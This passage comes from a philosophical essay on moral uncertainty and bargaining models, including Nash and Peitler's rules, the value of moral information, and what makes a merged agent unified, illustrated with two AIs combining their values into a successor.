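It is also unclear whether a bargaining model can explain why a morally uncertain person should seek moral information. Plant describes a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that further study would leave her evenly divided. The first theory's representative would gain resources from the study and the second's would lose them. (Plant's post reverses the two.) Neither has any interest in finding out what is true. Plant suggests adding undecided sub-agents, who would benefit from forming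 a view. But an undecided sub-agent would need its own way of acting under moral uncertainty, which is what the model was supposed to provide.

Lloyd replies that the example is slightly odd, because someone who expects the evidence to leave her at 50% should already be at 50%. Lloyd's main answer is that the representatives would still give up something to consult an oracle, because each expects to be proved right. Afterwards, the losing representative is as convinced as before but no longer receives any resources.

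The most the representatives would pay equals MEC's limit in Lloyd's example of two equally credible theories, but not in general. Suppose the head of the foundation divides her $10 million between representatives in proportion to her credences. The representative who sees no value in helping hens already controls $9.9 million and expects the oracle to add only the remaining $100,000, so they will refuse any fee above that, whereas MEC's limit was $2.7 million. The hens' representative would accept a much higher fee but can't persuade the other, because they can offer only a share of what they will control if the oracle confirms their theory, and the other representative is certain that it won't.

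So a bargaining model can explain why moral information has some value, but here the amount the agent would pay for it depends on the size of the smaller share, not on how much good the answer might do. Someone who distrusts tiny credences in enormous stakes may prefer the lower figure. I would count that figure against the model, though, because spending money to check whether a worry is justified is much less fanatical than acting on the worry.

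### What a merged agent can still discover

An agent with fixed weights can still learn more about its options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study an agent that divides an act into more specific versions and works out how much it values each. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that if examining one's best option this way uses no time or other resources, it has positive expected value under two conditions. The agent must expect the option to turn out, on average, as good as it now thinks, and it must think that the versions might differ in value. The agent gains because it can choose the better version instead of accepting the average.

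Suppose there are two ways to eradicate the disease in a3. Vaccination scores 20 on the all-species view and culling scores 10, while both score 9 on the humans-only view. A merged agent with equal weights that notices the difference chooses vaccination, and its total rises from 12 to 14.5.

Such a discovery can also hurt one of the builders. If the two versions scored (25, 3) and (5, 15), the merged agent would choose the first, for a total of 14, and the all-species AI would gain 10 points while the humans-only AI would lose 6. London and Mohseni prove that under Nash bargaining both sides can expect to gain from looking more closely, at least when two parties in symmetrical positions divide something whose parts they may value differently. Two AIs therefore have a reason to examine their options before they fix the weights, while each can still refuse a deal.

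Abdullah could not learn from any of this whether animals count. London and Mohseni discuss making existing commitments more precise, which a merged agent can do as well as a person can.

### Bargaining once or at every choice

If two AIs bargain once, over everything their successor might do, and then fix the weights on their two utility functions, the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, as Harsanyi's theorem describes. It no longer needs a disagreement point. The AIs could instead build a successor that keeps a delegate for each of them and has the delegates bargain afresh at every choice. If the delegates use Nash's product of gains, the successor will violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, should not change which one is preferred.

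To prove that the Nash rule can violate the independence axiom, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an agent that is indifferent between two options, A and B. Mixing some chance of A into both options leaves A unchanged but turns B into a lottery between A and B. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between A and this lottery, but under the Nash rule it can strictly prefer the lottery.

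Suppose that, in the example of Abdullah's grants, only the cash transfers (a1) and the leaflets (a2) are available, and that disagreement scores (10, 0). Each option gains 10 on one view and nothing on the other, so the product of its gains is 0 and the two options tie. A fair coin toss between them has an expected gain of 5 on each view, for a product of 25, so the rule ranks the toss above both options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC must break some axiom of expected utility theory.

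An agent whose delegates bargain afresh at every choice may never act on the result of a coin toss. Suppose the coin selects a1. Before the agent pays out the money, the delegates meet again, with the same two options and the same disagreement point. Another toss still has a higher product than a1, so they toss again, and they never fund anything. To avoid this, they must bind themselves to the first result, which means they no longer bargain afresh at every choice.

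### A bargaining rule without the coin toss

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) regards the preference for tossing coins as a reason to replace Nash's rule. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule recommends a coin toss. But if the arbitrator's own preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the toss is worth the average of the two allocations, so it can't be worth more than both.

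Peitler turns this into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". If a rule selects an option when lotteries are unavailable, it must also select that option when lotteries are allowed. Under a second axiom, a rule that selects two options when lotteries are allowed must also select every lottery between them. Peitler adds four familiar requirements: efficiency, independence from the parties' units, equal treatment of parties in symmetrical positions, and a weaker form of Nash's condition about removing options. The weaker form applies only if the removal leaves each party's best attainable result unchanged.

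Only one rule satisfies all six. It considers the options that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and maximises

*g*₁/*m*₁ + *g*₂/*m*₂,

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the parties' gains over disagreement and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the largest gains that each could get from those options. Each party's scale therefore runs from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best attainable result. If the parties have unequal bargaining power, each term gets a weight. Peitler derives the weighted form by dropping equal treatment and adding two axioms, one about continuity and one about independence.

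With disagreement at (10, 0), this is the same as giving the two views equal ranges over a1, a2 and a3, so disease eradication wins, as it does under Nash's rule. The rules differ if the fallback is a fair coin toss between the two AIs' favourite grants, which scores (15, 5). Nash's rule then selects a 78% chance of a3 and a 22% chance of a2. Under Peitler's rule, a3 is exactly as good as any lottery between a3 and a2 in which the chance of a2 is 4/9 or less, so even a slight difference in bargaining power decides which AI gets the whole benefit of the deal. If the all-species AI has slightly more, the weighted rule selects the 4/9 chance, which leaves the humans-only AI with the 5 points it could have expected anyway. If the humans-only AI has slightly more, the rule selects a3 for certain, and the all-species AI gains nothing.

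Peitler accepts that a fair rule need not give the parties equal expected gains, and notes that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one side in over 94.5% of its cases. On this view, a coin toss seems fair for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the rule. People like to see that they had an equal chance, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. The first reason doesn't apply to moral theories, which have no feelings about how they lost. Two AIs have a different reason to want a lottery, since whichever would otherwise lose might refuse to merge. But they can hold the lottery before they build their successor, and the successor doesn't need to like lotteries.

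Peitler's rule makes each bargain rational on its own, but the agent's preferences can differ from one bargain to the next. A humans-only point counts as much as an all-species point when the disagreement point is (10, 0), but twice as much when the fallback is to fund nothing. An agent that applied the rule afresh each time would therefore keep changing its exchange rate between the two kinds of points. It would also still be indifferent in each of Jenny's two choices if it took them separately, and would find the good compromise only by considering them together. To have the same preferences in all its decisions, the agent has to stop bargaining and keep one set of weights.

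### Several values and no doubt

A merged agent may be more like a person who has several values than one who has moral doubts. Suppose Abdullah is sure that human welfare and animal welfare both matter for their own sake, and has decided how much of one he would give up for the other. His weights represent how much he cares about each, not how likely each is to be what matters. If an oracle offered to tell him which of the two was the true value, he would have no use for the answer, because he thinks they both are.

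Such a pluralist might still use a parliament if he had not settled on a rate of exchange. London and Mohseni report two explanations from the philosopher Isaac Levi for lacking one. The person may not have had time to work it out, or there may be no unique rate to find. They add that some moral theories forbid exchange, as when Kantians deny that a person has a price. If Abdullah merely lacks time, he is partly uncertain, and further thought has value for him. If there is no unique rate or exchange is forbidden, the number of seats has to represent the importance of each value rather than a credence, so arguments that start from the probability of a theory no longer apply.

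Pluralism could also explain why so many people want to split their donations. An uncertain donor who refuses the coin toss with the £1,000 bonus goes against every theory she takes seriously. A pluralist can refuse it without this conflict because she may care that both causes get something, a preference of her own that appears in neither column. If people want to split for this reason, their intuitions are weak evidence for any theory of moral uncertainty.

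A merged agent that maximises a fixed sum has no preference for balance unless its builders add one. It also can't reconsider how much it cares about each thing, as most pluralists do from time to time.

### What makes it one agent

On the simplest account, an agent is anything whose choices are coherent enough for us to explain them by a single set of beliefs and preferences. Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, in which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. If only weights remain after a merger, the merged agent easily counts as one agent, but this account gives us no reason to say that it contains a parliament. Its totals of 10, 10, 12 and −25 are the average of its builders' two columns, but also of 0, 0, 4 and −50 with 20, 20, 20 and 0, which neither builder held. If delegates survive and bargain afresh, the merged agent may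 not count as one agent, because its exchange rate changes from one decision to the next.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard argues that a person must resolve conflicts among her motives because she has only one body to act with. Korsgaard also finds unity in the standpoint from which a person deliberates, where she regards herself as choosing between her desires, not as waiting to see which is strongest. Korsgaard compares this to a state, whose citizens become a single agent by adopting a way to settle disputes and act together. On this account, surviving delegates could form one agent even if they disagree about everything, provided that they accept the procedure's verdicts as their own decisions and not just as a truce. The merger with only weights is a harder case because it has no conflict left to resolve. It seems closer to a creature that follows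 its strongest desire if it can't ask whether its weights give it good reasons to act, but if it can ask, those weights may not stay fixed.

Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) gives a different verdict on surviving delegates. For Rovane, a single person exists wherever there is a commitment to deliberate from one point of view, which means considering everything relevant together and acting on the overall conclusion. A group could therefore be one person, and one human being could contain several. Delegates who bargain don't share a point of view in this sense, because each considers only what would serve its own theory. However well their constitution works, they remain separate agents who cooperate. They would become one agent only if they pooled their reasons and asked what would be best overall. A merged agent with only weights and no delegates does consider everything together,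 and would count as one agent if it were committed to doing so.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation is an agent in its own right only if it has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. Voting often prevents this. Suppose three delegates agree to fund a project only if it is both legal and likely to work. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only legal, and the third thinks it is only likely to work. By majority vote, the group then holds that the project is legal and that it is likely to work, but refuses to fund it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid such inconsistencies if it lets members each hold any consistent set of views, treats the members alike, and settles every question in the same way from their views on that question alone. A group agent must therefore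 sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

By this standard, a parliament that votes on one motion at a time is not reliably an agent, but delegates who survive the merger could form an agent if they let earlier decisions constrain later ones. They would also have a real parliament, though nothing in the account requires its seats to stay fixed. A merger that keeps only weights is an agent too, but not a group agent, because it no longer has any members. Its weights are fixed because no delegates remain to renegotiate them, so "parliament" is a better description of how its builders reached their compromise than of the agent they built.
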